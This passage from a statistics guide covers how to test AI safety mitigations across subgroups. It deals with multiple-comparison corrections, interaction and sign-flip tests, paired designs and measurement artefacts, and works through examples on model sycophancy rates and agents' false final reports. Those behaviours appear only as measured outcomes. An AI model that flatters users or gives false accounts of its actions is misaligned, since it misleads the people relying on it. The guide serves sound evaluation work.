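With the **Bonferroni** correction, the evaluators divide 0.05 by the number of tests, six, and compare every p-value with the result, 0.0083. Only the Swahili result meets this threshold. The chance of at least one false positive, called the familywise error rate, cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, 6 × 0.0083 ≈ 5%, however the tests are related.

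With **Holm's method**, the evaluators test the p-values from smallest to largest and stop at the first failure. The threshold for each test is 0.05 divided by the number of tests left, including the current one. Swahili passes at 0.05/6 and English at 0.05/5, but Spanish fails at 0.05/4. Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects. Suppose the review step does nothing in three of the languages. When the evaluators first reach one of them, at least three languages are left, so the threshold is at most 0.05/3, the Bonferroni threshold for those three alone.

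**Fixed order.** The evaluators test the languages in the planned order, each at the full 0.05, and stop at the first failure. English and Spanish pass and Hindi fails. Swahili comes later in the order, so they cannot claim an effect there even though it has the smallest p-value. The familywise error rate is again at most 5%, because any false positive requires a significant result in the first language on the list where the mitigation does nothing. The order needs careful thought. In a more extreme example from the US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a first p-value of 0.59 rules out any claim about a second one of 0.001.

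**Benjamini-Hochberg.** The evaluators rank the p-values from smallest to largest and give the one at rank k a threshold of k × 0.05/6. They find the largest p-value that is within its threshold and count it and every smaller one as significant. Arabic, at rank four, passes with 0.031 against 0.0333. Spanish misses its own threshold but still counts because its p-value is smaller than Arabic's, so four effects are significant in total.

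Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when there are none. With six slices and four significant results, the cutoff is 0.0333 because six slices with no real effect would produce 0.2 false positives on average at that cutoff, which is 5% of four. If the mitigation does nothing in any slice, every significant result is a false positive and the share is 100% whenever there is one, so the chance of at least one false positive is also at most 5%. The procedure is more lenient than Holm only when some effects are real.

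The guarantee holds when the p-values are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence (*Finding distributions that differ, with false discovery rate control*). For other kinds of dependence, *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* points to a stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli.

Holm suits evaluators who will report each gain as a finding, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits those choosing slices to retest. Every correction makes real effects harder to detect. With 100 requests per arm, a Bonferroni correction for 12 slices cuts the chance of detecting the first section's 10 pp gain in Swahili from about half to about 19%. To detect the gain 80% of the time, the evaluators would need about 340 Swahili requests per arm with the correction, compared with 200 without it. Correction also makes harms harder to detect, so an evaluator who corrects the gains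 should still list harms found without correction as warnings.

### Fifteen comparisons between models

The choice of correction can change the conclusions from a real benchmark. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, reanalysed the answers of six small open models to 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. The models' accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairwise differences between models, five were significant before correction, and only three remained significant after Bonferroni or Holm correction.

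One of the three was borderline. Its p-value was just below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 in a direct comparison of the two models' answers, but just above it, at 0.0034, in a statistical model of all six at once.

Mandujano Reyes seems to go too far in concluding that the two comparisons that lost significance in the reanalysis are indistinguishable from noise. Their p-values were 0.009 and 0.010, and Benjamini-Hochberg, which the reanalysis did not use, would keep both, because the threshold at rank five is 5 × 0.05/15 = 0.0167. If all six models were equally good, we would expect 0.75 false positives among 15 tests, but five were significant. Most of the five differences are probably real, but the data can't support a firm claim about each of them.

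### Which tests belong to the family

People disagree about which tests to count when correcting for multiple testing. Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that it depends on the claim. If an evaluator claims that the review step helps in at least one of 12 languages, a positive result in any of the 12 tests would support the claim, so the evaluator should correct for all of them. A claim that the step helps in Swahili relies on one test, and the chance of a false positive in that test is 5% however many other languages the study includes. On this view, correcting the Swahili claim only makes a real effect harder to detect.

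Rubin's argument is sound for a slice that the evaluators would have reported whatever the result, perhaps because the Swahili team had asked for it. It gives little reason to trust a typical slice-only gain, which evaluators single out because its p-value is small. If Hindi had had the p-value of 0.004 instead, they would have highlighted Hindi. A reader who sees only the winning slice is in effect reading a claim that at least one slice improved, and needs to know how many slices the evaluators tested.

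The number of comparisons is often larger than it looks. In a drug trial, results for separate doses, time points or subgroups can each add to the count, according to the FDA. In an AI test, models, prompts and ways of grading the answers can also add to it. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the example of eight models tried with five prompts. These make 40 combinations, and comparing every pair takes 780 tests. Readers can seldom work out how many comparisons the researchers made. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* cites a review in which 40 of 59 drug trials did not make clear whether the researchers had planned their subgroup analyses.

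Evaluators can settle the matter by declaring the family in advance. Wang (2026) did so in *Callability Is Not Operability*, which tested changes to the interface between AI agents and their tools on GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Wang named seven main comparisons, each pooled over the three models, and applied the Holm correction to all seven as one family. All seven passed with a corrected p-value of 0.0007. This is about seven times the smallest p-value that the study's 10,000 random reshuffles could give, so the correction made no practical difference.

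Wang planned to treat results for single models as secondary and to correct them for multiple comparisons with the Benjamini-Hochberg method. One change let the agent check what its actions had done before it reported back. This cut false final reports by 27.8 percentage points overall, but by 47.9 points on DeepSeek, 35.4 on Qwen and not at all on GPT, which already reported more cautiously. Only eight groups of related tasks contributed to the comparison between models, so Wang used it to interpret the results and did not count it as confirmed. Wang fixed the plan before looking at the combined results but did not register it publicly, so readers have to take Wang's word for the order of events.

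### Slices invented after seeing the data

Evaluators cannot declare a family of tests in advance if they define the slice by looking at the results. "Libra or Gemini" is one of 66 possible pairs of star signs, and one of 4,094 possible groups that contain some but not all of the 12 signs. The researchers did not test all of these, but they could have ended up with any of them, so a correction for 12 tests would be far too lenient.

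Peto's first remedy is to name a single subgroup before the trial and predict the direction of the difference. For example, researchers testing clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks expected more benefit the earlier treatment began, and some planned their analysis around that expectation. Peto warns that planning several such subgroups can still lead to badly wrong answers. Another remedy is to look at a more frequent outcome that responds similarly to the treatment, such as recurrence of a cancer instead of death. An AI evaluator whose test has few serious violations could likewise check whether the slice pattern appears in a measure that includes minor ones.

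Some methods let evaluators search freely among slices they listed beforehand. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, describes procedures that give a minimum number of real effects for every possible group of tests. With high probability, all of these minimums are correct at once. An evaluator could therefore look at the results, pick out four African languages and state that the mitigation has a real effect in at least two of them, though perhaps without knowing which two. If evaluators defined the slices after seeing the results, they need a fresh set of requests to test them.

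### Slices that overlap

The formula 1 − 0.95ᵏ is exact only for independent tests. A request in Swahili about passwords belongs to both a language slice and a topic slice, so the results for those slices tend to be correlated. Results also tend to be correlated when several models answer the same questions. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and compared all six pairs. At least one comparison was significant in 19% of runs, whereas six independent tests would give 26%. A Bonferroni correction, which is slightly stricter than necessary here, lowered the rate to 4.2%.

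Correlation between tests does not change the expected number of false positives. The 120 tests of a useless mitigation still produce six on average, but they tend to occur together, so one study may have none and another may have twenty. Several significant gains in overlapping subgroups can therefore all result from one chance fluctuation.

Resampling accounts for the overlap between slices. If both arms contain the same requests, the evaluators can randomly swap the "with" and "without" labels within each request, recompute every slice effect, and record the largest ratio of effect to standard error. They repeat this thousands of times and set the threshold at the ratio exceeded in only 5% of the shuffles. A slice's observed ratio has to exceed that threshold. The threshold is lower when the slices overlap more. For AI tests with at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure,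 a stepwise version of this method, over Bonferroni.

Corrections that exploit correlation can fail badly when opposite effects cancel. *Family‐Wise Error Rate Control in Clinical Trials With Overlapping Populations* (Luschei and Brannath, 2026) gives an example with three subgroups, making up one sixth, one sixth and two thirds of patients. The treatment's effect is 0 in the first subgroup, +4 in the second and −1 in the third, so the average is zero both in the whole population and in the last two subgroups together. But a trial recruits patients at random, and a few extra from the second subgroup push the measured average up. The standard analysis treats the recruited mix as the true one, so it underestimates the noise. It gave a false positive in 18 to 19% of simulated trials, against a target of 2.5%.

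The effects in that example are very large, at two and eight times the normal spread between patients. With smaller effects, the error rate was 6.5%, and a resampling method that also redrew the size of each subgroup lowered it to about 3%. This problem affects evaluators who sample requests from live traffic, but not those who fix the number of requests in each slice and make claims only about that mix.

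### Is "no effect at all" the right starting point?

Gelman and colleagues reject the premise used so far, that the error to guard against is finding an effect when the true effect is exactly zero. They think hardly any treatment has exactly no effect and hardly any two groups respond in exactly the same way, so strict false positives almost never happen. They worry more about getting the direction of an effect wrong or badly misjudging its size.

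Gelman and colleagues use the example of a programme of home visits and child care for premature and underweight babies, tested at eight sites. Without correction, the programme had a significant effect at seven sites. The Bonferroni correction left five significant, and controlling the false discovery rate left six. Gelman and colleagues object that Bonferroni widens the confidence intervals without changing the estimates, which makes real effects harder to find. They prefer a hierarchical model, which moves the sites' estimates towards each other.

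AI tests give some support to the premise. In Gringras's sycophancy results, the same set-up moved two models in opposite directions, each by more than five standard errors, and no reasonable correction would remove effects of that size. Models from different companies are different systems, so it would be odd if a mitigation affected both identically.

But dropping the assumption that the true effect is zero does not make small slices more trustworthy. Suppose the review step has a true benefit of 1 pp in one of the 12 slices, and the standard error is about 6 pp. The estimate will suggest harm in about 44% of tests. To be statistically significant, it must be at least 12 pp in either direction, which is twelve times the true effect. About a third of the significant estimates will have the wrong sign.

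An evaluator who finds a zero effect implausible can instead test against the smallest effect that matters, which the FDA also allows. With the first section's 2 pp margin, a slice gain would count only if its whole confidence interval lay above 2 pp. The interval for the Swahili gain runs from 0.2 to 19.8 pp, so it would fail that test even if Swahili were the only language examined.

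## How do you test whether the effect differs between subgroups?

Suppose the review step cuts violations from 20% to 10% on Swahili requests and from 20% to 11% on Hindi requests, with 100 requests per arm in each language. The reduction is 10 percentage points in Swahili (standard error 5.0, p = 0.046) and 9 percentage points in Hindi (standard error 5.1, p = 0.08). An evaluator who tests each language separately will report that the review step works in Swahili but not in Hindi, although the two results differ by one violation.

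It is a mistake to read a difference in significance as a difference in effect. Gelman and Stern make this point in the title of their paper *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). The point holds even when the p-values are far apart. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would call very strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which they would ignore. The first estimate is 2.8 standard errors from zero and the second is 1.3, so they are 1.5 standard errors apart. But the difference between two equally noisy estimates has a standard error about 1.4 times as large as either one's, so the gap is only 1.1 times its own standard error. If the two effects were identical, a gap at least that large would still occur in more than a quarter of tests.

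Medical researchers often make this error. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes a review of 63 heart-disease trials, 21 of which claimed a subgroup effect. In 14 of the 21, the claim was based on separate tests within subgroups.

### Testing the difference itself

An interaction test asks directly whether two slice effects differ. If the effects are d₁ and d₂, with standard errors s₁ and s₂, and the slices share no requests, the test statistic is

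z = (d₁ − d₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

The null hypothesis is that the mitigation has the same effect in both slices, whatever that effect is. The difference between the effects is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96. For Swahili and Hindi, the effects differ by 1 pp with a standard error of 7.1 pp, so z is 0.14 and the p-value is 0.89.

The same test applies to the first section's dilution example, in which the review step gained 10 pp on 100 Swahili requests per arm and nothing on the other 900. The difference between the effect in Swahili and the effect in the other languages is therefore 10 pp, with a standard error of 5.3 pp (z = 1.9, p = 0.06). The evidence that the review step works in Swahili is borderline, and the evidence that it works better in Swahili than in the other languages is slightly weaker. The right comparison is with the other languages, not the aggregate,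 because the aggregate includes the Swahili requests.

Some evaluators check whether the two subgroups' confidence intervals overlap instead of testing the interaction, but this check is too strict. When two estimates are equally precise, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only once the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, while the interaction test becomes significant at 2.8.

*Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* recommends interaction tests over separate tests for cancer trials too.

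### Two models that moved in opposite directions

Gringras's sycophancy results are an example of a large interaction. They compare direct calls with the map-reduce scaffold, and each model answered about 500 questions in each set-up. The table gives the change in the share of non-sycophantic answers, with standard errors that treat the two set-ups as independent samples.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (pp) | Standard error (pp) | Change ÷ standard error | Squared |
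|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 | 2.5 | +7.6 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 | 3.2 | +1.0 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 | 3.0 | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 | 3.0 | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 | 3.1 | −5.5 | 30.1 |

The changes for Llama 4 and Opus 4.6 differ by 35.6 pp. The standard error of that difference is √(2.5² + 3.1²), or about 4 pp, so z is about 9.

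However, these two models are the extremes of five, and the study's models disagreed most visibly on sycophancy under map-reduce. Correcting for that selection doesn't change the conclusion, because comparing every pair of models on every benchmark and scaffold would take only 165 tests, and a z of 9 has a p-value of about 2 in 10¹⁹. The selection probably exaggerates the gap a little, so a repeat of the experiment would likely find somewhat less than 35.6 pp.

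A joint test compares all the slices at once, so the evaluator doesn't have to pick a pair. The evaluator averages the slice effects, giving more weight to the more precise ones, then divides each effect's distance from that average by the effect's standard error, squares the results and adds them up. If the mitigation has the same effect in all k slices, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which has an expected value of k − 1. For the five models, the total is about 88, compared with an expected value of 4 and a threshold of 9.5 for significance at the 5% level.

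Gringras ran similar joint tests across all three scaffolds. For sycophancy alone, the statistic is 183.9 with 12 degrees of freedom, where anything above 21 is significant. The preregistered test covers all six models and all four benchmarks, and its statistic is 493.2 with 15 degrees of freedom (p < 10⁻⁹⁴). The result does not depend on Opus 4.6, since the statistic is still 314.9 without it.

These numbers are strong evidence that the models respond differently to scaffolds, but a joint test cannot show which models differ or whether any effect changes direction. Some of the 493.2 may also come from averaging over different questions, because Gemini 3 Pro's average leaves out the sycophancy set.

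### The same test in a regression

Most statistical software tests interactions through a regression with a product term. For Llama 4 and Opus 4.6, the regression is

share of safe answers = b₀ + b₁M + b₂O + b₃(M × O)

where M is 1 under map-reduce and 0 for direct calls, and O is 1 for Opus and 0 for Llama. The product M × O is 1 only for Opus under map-reduce. Each coefficient can be read off the table:

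- b₀ = 11.0, Llama's score with direct calls
- b₁ = +18.8, the effect of map-reduce on Llama
- b₂ = +38.0, Opus's lead over Llama with direct calls
- b₃ = −35.6, the amount by which the effect on Opus differs from the effect on Llama

Adding all four gives 32.2, Opus's score under map-reduce. Without the product term, the regression would force the effect of map-reduce to be the same for both models. The interaction test checks whether b₃ is zero.

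When the outcome is yes or no, researchers often use logistic regression, which has the same terms but predicts the logarithm of the odds instead of the rate. *Identifying significant gene‐environment interactions using a combination of screening testing* uses it to test whether a gene's effect on disease depends on a person's environment. On the log-odds scale, the z for the two models is 8.9, almost the same as before. With less extreme data, the choice of scale can change the result.

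The regression form is useful when slices overlap or there are many of them. An evaluator can include language, topic and model together, with a product term for each, and test these terms one at a time or jointly. Each extra product term adds a comparison, so interaction tests also need the corrections for multiple comparisons.

### Testing for a sign flip

A significant interaction does not establish that a mitigation helps some slices and harms others, because the mitigation may help every slice by different amounts. Gail and Simon published the standard test for such sign flips in 1985. Its null hypothesis is that either no slice is harmed or no slice benefits.

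The evaluator divides each slice effect by its standard error and squares the result, as in the last two columns of the table, then adds up the squares separately for slices with a gain and slices with a loss. The test uses only the smaller sum, because showing a sign flip requires convincing evidence of both a gain and a loss. If the smaller sum is above a critical value, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis that no two slices have effects of opposite sign.

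The critical value depends on the number of slices. Held (2024), in *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*, gives the formula for the p-value as part of a function for the programming language R. Solving it for a p-value of 5% gives:

| Number of slices | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical value | 2.71 | 4.23 | 5.43 | 6.50 | 12.60 |

The thresholds are set for the case where the test is most likely to give a false positive, which is when the mitigation helps greatly in one slice and does nothing in the rest. Each of the remaining slices then has an even chance of showing a loss, and the squares of those chance losses make up the smaller sum. More slices add more chance losses, so the threshold has to rise. With two slices, the threshold is 2.71, the square of 1.645, so one effect must be more than 1.645 standard errors above zero and the other more than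 1.645 standard errors below it.

On the sycophancy figures, the gains sum to about 59 and the losses to about 32. The smaller sum is far above the critical value of 6.50, and the p-value is about 3 in 10 million. For Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 alone, the smaller sum is 30.1 and the critical value is 2.71. So the effect does change sign between models, at least for these questions and this way of scoring them.

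Nearly all the evidence of harm comes from Opus, though. Without it, the only loss is DeepSeek's, and the smaller sum drops to 2.0, well short of the 5.43 needed for four models. The data support the claim that map-reduce makes one model more sycophantic and another less so, but not the broader claim that models in general divide into those it helps and those it harms.

### When there is an interaction but no proven reversal

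*Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles, 2014) discusses a trial in which the two tests disagree. The trial tested whether cooling patients during surgery for a burst brain aneurysm improved their recovery. Cooling made little difference overall, with good outcomes in 66% of cooled patients and 63% of the others. Among men the figures were 69% and 57%, and among women 64% and 66%.

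The p-value was 0.03 in the ordinary interaction test but above 0.2 in the Gail-Simon test. The apparent harm to women is only about 0.4 standard errors from zero, so it adds almost nothing to the smaller sum. The trial therefore gives some evidence that cooling affects men and women differently, but hardly any that it harms women.

Bayman and colleagues also calculated the probability of a sign flip directly. Their initial assumptions put it at 16%, and the trial data raised it to 64%. But that calculation counted sign flips of any size. When they required a benefit of about 10 percentage points in one sex and a harm of the same size in the other, the probability was effectively zero. Almost all the probability was split between cooling having no meaningful effect on either sex (52%) and having a meaningful benefit for men only (48%). An evaluator who has chosen 2 pp as the margin for effects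 too small to matter could similarly calculate the probability that the mitigation gains more than 2 pp in one slice and loses more than 2 pp in another.

A non-significant Gail-Simon test doesn't show that no subgroup is harmed, because the test misses most real cases where a treatment helps some subgroups and harms others. *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) considers a trial at ten equally large hospitals with an 80% chance of detecting the average benefit. If the treatment harms patients at two of the hospitals by as much as it helps the average patient, the Gail-Simon test has at most a 35% chance of detecting the reversal. If it harms patients that much at only one hospital, the chance is at most 22%.

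Boos and colleagues also simulated six patterns of effects that each included a real sign flip. The ordinary interaction test was significant in 77% to 100% of runs across the patterns. The Gail-Simon test was significant in 4% to 76%, and in four of the six patterns it never exceeded 16%. It did well only when effects were large in both directions. They worry that researchers who find an interaction but fail to detect a sign flip will wrongly dismiss the interaction as unimportant.

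The paper's alternative is to divide the spread of the slice effects by the average effect. This works badly for a mitigation whose average effect is near zero, because dividing by a number close to zero gives very unstable results.

A variant of the Gail-Simon test may suit safety evaluators better. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual for a widely used statistics program, describes a version that uses differences between rates, measured in percentage points. Besides the usual test, it provides one-sided tests, including one whose null hypothesis is that the effect is positive in every slice. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether a mitigation harms anyone can use that test without also having to prove a benefit elsewhere.

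### Why interactions need large samples

Clinical trials rarely have enough patients to detect interactions, because the difference between two subgroup effects is estimated less precisely than the aggregate effect. Suppose a test has two slices of equal size and its aggregate effect has a standard error of s. Each slice has half the requests, so each slice effect has a standard error of √2 × s. The difference between the two slice effects then has a standard error of √(2s² + 2s²) = 2s.

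Suppose the mitigation has an aggregate effect of 4 pp, averaged over two equal slices with effects of 6 pp and 2 pp. The interaction, which is the difference between the slice effects, is also 4 pp, but its standard error is twice that of the aggregate effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the evaluator needs four times as many requests to estimate the interaction as precisely as the aggregate effect. If the slice effects are 5 pp and 3 pp, the interaction is only 2 pp, and the evaluator needs sixteen times as many requests to have the same chance of detecting it as the aggregate effect. A test with an 80% chance of detecting the aggregate effect has about a 29% chance of detecting the interaction in the first case and 11% in the second.

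In general, detecting an interaction r times as large as the aggregate effect takes 4/r² times the sample needed to detect the aggregate effect. When r is 2, the sample doesn't need to grow, which agrees with a result by Wang and Hung reported in *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*. Unequal slices require a larger sample. If one slice holds only a tenth of the requests, an interaction as large as the aggregate effect needs about eleven times the sample instead of four.

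Ratios of this kind are no use for planning when the aggregate effect is close to zero, so an evaluator should work from the smallest difference in percentage points that would matter. On that scale, cancellation is much easier to detect than dilution. In the first section's cancellation example, the review step gained 8 pp on model A and lost 8 pp on model B. The difference is 16 pp with a standard error of 3.5 pp, so z is about 4.5, higher than for either model alone. In the dilution example, the difference between Swahili and the other languages is at most the Swahili gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the evaluators would need about 225 Swahili requests per arm, with the other languages increased in proportion.

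A non-significant interaction test is therefore poor evidence that a mitigation works equally well in every subgroup. If the 1,000 requests per arm fall into two equal slices, the standard error of the interaction is about 3.6 pp, and the 95% interval extends about 7 pp on either side of the estimate. Even if the estimated effect is the same in both slices, an evaluator cannot rule out a true difference of 6 pp. To claim that the effects are the same, the evaluator has to run an equivalence test on the difference between them.

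### The same questions in both arms

Running the same questions through both arms cancels the noise that the arms share, as Arawjo notes. Gringras's sycophancy data include 2,473 pairs in which the same model answered the same question in both arms. Under map-reduce, 336 answers changed from sycophantic to non-sycophantic and 330 changed the other way, for a net gain of 0.24 pp. Treating the arms as independent gives a standard error of about 1.3 pp. A paired analysis uses only the answers that changed, and because gains and losses nearly balance, its standard error is close to √666/2,473, or 1.0 pp.

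That second figure is slightly too small because the calculation treats the pairs as independent, even though all five models answered the same 500 questions. An oddly worded question may affect several models at once. Gringras allowed for this by resampling whole questions with all their answers, and the resulting interval implies a standard error of about 1.1 pp.

The choice of interval method can decide whether a result is significant. For the ReAct scaffold's small pooled effect of −0.8 pp, the interval that ignores pairing runs from −1.7 to +0.2 pp and includes zero, while the interval from resampling questions runs from −1.2 to −0.2 pp and excludes zero.

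The natural unit for an interaction between two models is again the question. The evaluator subtracts the change in Opus's answer to each question from the change in Llama's, then calculates the average of these 500 differences and its standard error. The z of 9 above doesn't account for this pairing by question. But given the four published rates, no pattern of correlation between the answers could push the standard error above about 6.7 pp, so z would still be at least 5.

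That bound still assumes the 500 questions are independent. But z would fall from 9 to below 1.96 only if they provided no more information than about 24 independent questions.

Sharing questions between slices also affects the Gail-Simon test, which assumes that the slice effects are independent. Bayman and colleagues mention an extension by Russek-Cohen and Simon for two correlated effects. With more than two models, an evaluator could resample whole questions to estimate how the effects vary together.

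When the claim is about a type of model, the unit of analysis becomes the model. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a mitigation works better on open-weight models than on closed ones, and tests three of each. The test has six independent observations, however many questions each model answers. More questions make the estimate for each model more precise, but they give no further information about how much models of the same type differ. Having few items in a slice also limits the test, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics for comparisons with fewer than 15 items.

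### How often answers change on their own

A model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, because most systems choose each word partly at random. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in an agent that makes medical decisions. The paper focuses on fairness tests, which change only a patient's race, sex or insurance and count how often the agent's decision changes.

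Each of 16 invented patient cases was run ten times with nothing changed, and every pair of runs was compared on six yes-or-no decisions. The paired runs differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no set criteria. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

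An evaluator who counts how many answers change when the mitigation is switched on will therefore include many that would have changed anyway. The evaluator also can't simply subtract the background rate, which is how often two runs under the same condition differ. Suppose the assistant violates the policy on a given request with probability p without the mitigation and q with it. One run without the mitigation and one with it give different results with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this equals the average of the two background rates, 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), plus (p − q)².

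The effect barely raises the rate of changed answers because it enters as a square. If the review step halves the chance of a violation from 20% to 10% on every request, the background rates are 32% without the step and 18% with it, for an average of 25%. The rate of changed answers between the two conditions is 26%, so a large safety gain adds only one percentage point. An evaluator who had measured the background rate only without the review step would find fewer changes than the 32% they expected.

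Comparing rates of change between subgroups is even more misleading. A model that often gives inconsistent answers will show more changed answers than a consistent one, even if the mitigation affects neither, and that difference can look like an interaction.

The solution is to track the direction of each change. McNemar's test does this by comparing how many answers became safer with how many became less safe. If the mitigation does nothing, each change is equally likely to go either way, however unstable the model is. The test needs only one run per question. An interaction test on the average change also keeps the direction, so random changes make it less precise but do not bias it. But a McNemar test on all the models together would miss an effect that helps some models and harms others, because the 336 improvements and 330 deteriorations nearly cancel.

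Repeated runs make the estimates more precise only up to a point, because they average out the randomness in each answer but not the differences between questions. The evaluator should average the runs for each question before analysing the results, since five runs of 100 questions are not equivalent to 500 questions. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the disagreement between the medical agent's runs, with a 95% interval from 18% to 64%. Setting the model to always choose its most likely word eliminated the disagreement in three of the four models run locally, but a model hosted by a provider still gave inconsistent answers. Both methods also change the system being tested, so the results may not hold for users who get a single, randomly sampled answer.

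Evaluators can check for faults that affect a whole arm, such as a provider updating the model between the two arms, by running the complete test twice without the mitigation, on different days, and analysing the second run as though it were the mitigation arm. Rerunning individual prompts does not reveal these faults. Any slice effects or interactions that appear in this comparison cannot come from the mitigation. If Swahili seems to gain 10 pp here too, the original gain needs another explanation.

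## When is a real statistical difference an artefact of measurement?

Map-reduce made Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less sycophantic, and the difference between the two effects is far too large to be chance. A significance test cannot show why the effects differ. A user's opinions may influence the two models differently, or the difference may come from the scale of measurement, the answer format, the scoring program or the choice of slices. An evaluator can check most of these explanations, often without running the models again.

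### Percentage points and odds

Suppose the review step halves the odds of a violation on both of the company's models. Without review, model A violates the policy on 50% of requests, which is odds of 1 to 1. Review lowers the odds to 1 to 2, or a rate of 33.3%. Model B starts at 5%, or 1 to 19, and review lowers its odds to 1 to 38, or a rate of 2.6%. The effect on the odds is the same for both models, but the violation rate falls by 16.7 percentage points on model A and 2.4 on model B. With enough requests, this interaction between model and review will be statistically significant.

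An effect can also be equal in percentage points but unequal in odds. A drop of 10 pp cuts the odds by a third for a model that starts at 50%, and by more than half for one that starts at 20%. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* cites White and Elbourne for the general rule that a real treatment effect, if equal across subgroups on one scale, must be unequal on at least one other. The rule applies whenever the subgroups start from different rates, which they nearly always do. The review therefore advises researchers to choose the scale before the trial, on clinical grounds.

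The choice between percentage points and odds can change which benefit looks larger. In Gringras's main study, the critic raised the share of truthful answers from 83.5% to 87.6%. On the BBQ questions whose passage lacks the answer, it raised the share of correct "cannot tell" replies from 96.8% to 98.6%. The truthfulness gain is more than twice as large in percentage points, but the BBQ gain is larger in odds, because the critic multiplied the odds of a good answer by about 2.4 on the BBQ questions and by about 1.4 on the truthfulness questions.

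Percentage points suit a deployment decision because they reflect how many bad answers users will see. Odds may be better for testing whether a mitigation works in the same way on two models. An evaluator who finds that a mitigation's effect differs in size between subgroups should calculate the difference on both scales and, if it appears on only one, name that scale in the report.

No such change of scale can remove a sign flip. If the violation rate falls in a slice, the odds of a violation fall too, and so does every other measure that increases with the rate. This holds only for a single rate, though. Fukui's harm index combines three measures, so weighting them differently could change the sign of the effect.

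### No room to improve

A model that is already safe has little to gain from a mitigation, so gains in percentage points can differ widely between models even when each loses the same share of its errors. In Gringras's follow-up on reviewing instructions, forceful warnings about misconceptions cut errors on 300 TruthfulQA questions by about 60% for three models: from 22 to 9 for Gemini 3 Pro, 61 to 25 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 93 to 37 for Llama 4. Expressed as accuracy, these are gains of 4.3, 12.0 and 18.7 percentage points, which look like a large interaction. Starting points don't explain all the variation, since GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 lost only 32% and 39% of their errors.

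Opus 4.6 went from five errors to four. Even a perfect mitigation could have gained only 1.7 pp, so the near-zero gain is not evidence that the instructions fail on Opus. Because 1.7 pp is inside the ±2 pp margin, even a perfect mitigation would count as negligible in a precise enough equivalence test. Detecting an improvement would take a harder set of questions, on which the model fails more often.

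A floor limits losses in the same way. With direct calls, Llama 4 gave non-sycophantic answers to only 11.0% of the sycophancy questions, so its score could fall by at most 11 percentage points but rise by up to 89. Almost any change that makes its answers more random will therefore look like a benefit.

Gringras also compared starting scores with the effect of map-reduce across 23 combinations of model and benchmark. Higher starting scores tended to go with larger losses (a rank correlation of −0.41, p = 0.0495). Some of that pattern is automatic, because the effect is the map-reduce score minus the starting score. A starting score that is too high by chance makes the effect too low by the same amount. An evaluator can remove this link by ranking the models on one half of the questions and measuring the effect on the other half, although ceilings and floors would still affect the results.

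### Models that end up at the same rate

Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 ended at 32.2% and 29.8% on sycophancy, which fits the earlier suggestion that map-reduce makes models behave alike. Suppose it replaces a share λ of each model's answers with answers that are safe at a rate c, whatever the model. Then

score after = (1 − λ) × score before + λ × c

and the effect is λ × (c − score before). Models that start below c gain and models that start above it lose, so a single mechanism that treats every model alike produces a sign flip.

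The scores for Opus and Llama fit this equation exactly if λ is 0.94 and c is 31%. Two parameters can always fit two scores, so only the other three models test the equation. It predicts 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2, which scored 30.4%, and 31.1% for Mistral Large 2, which scored 33.4%. Each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so both predictions are good. A common pull therefore describes four of the five models, but clearly not GPT-5.2, which scored 45.8% against a prediction of 31.8%.

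Guessing could produce a common rate, but Gringras does not state how many options each sycophancy question has. With two options, guessing would give 50%, which could explain Llama's rise but not Opus's fall, because Opus was already at 49.0%. With three options of which one counts as safe, guessing would give 33%, close to the fitted rate.

Other figures are evidence against pure guessing. Given each model's two scores, about 44% of the 2,473 paired answers should have switched between sycophantic and non-sycophantic if the map-reduce answers were unrelated to the direct ones, but only 27% did. These percentages combine all five models, so they cannot rule out guessing by Opus or Llama alone.

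For Opus and Llama, the sub-questions provide better evidence. When the sub-questions left out the user's politics, values and opinions, 46.0% of Opus's answers were safe, close to its score with direct calls. When they included such details, only 18.7% were. Llama's rates were 35.8% and 12.4%, and the lower one is close to its score with direct calls. The two similar totals therefore average very different rates, which random guesses would be unlikely to produce.

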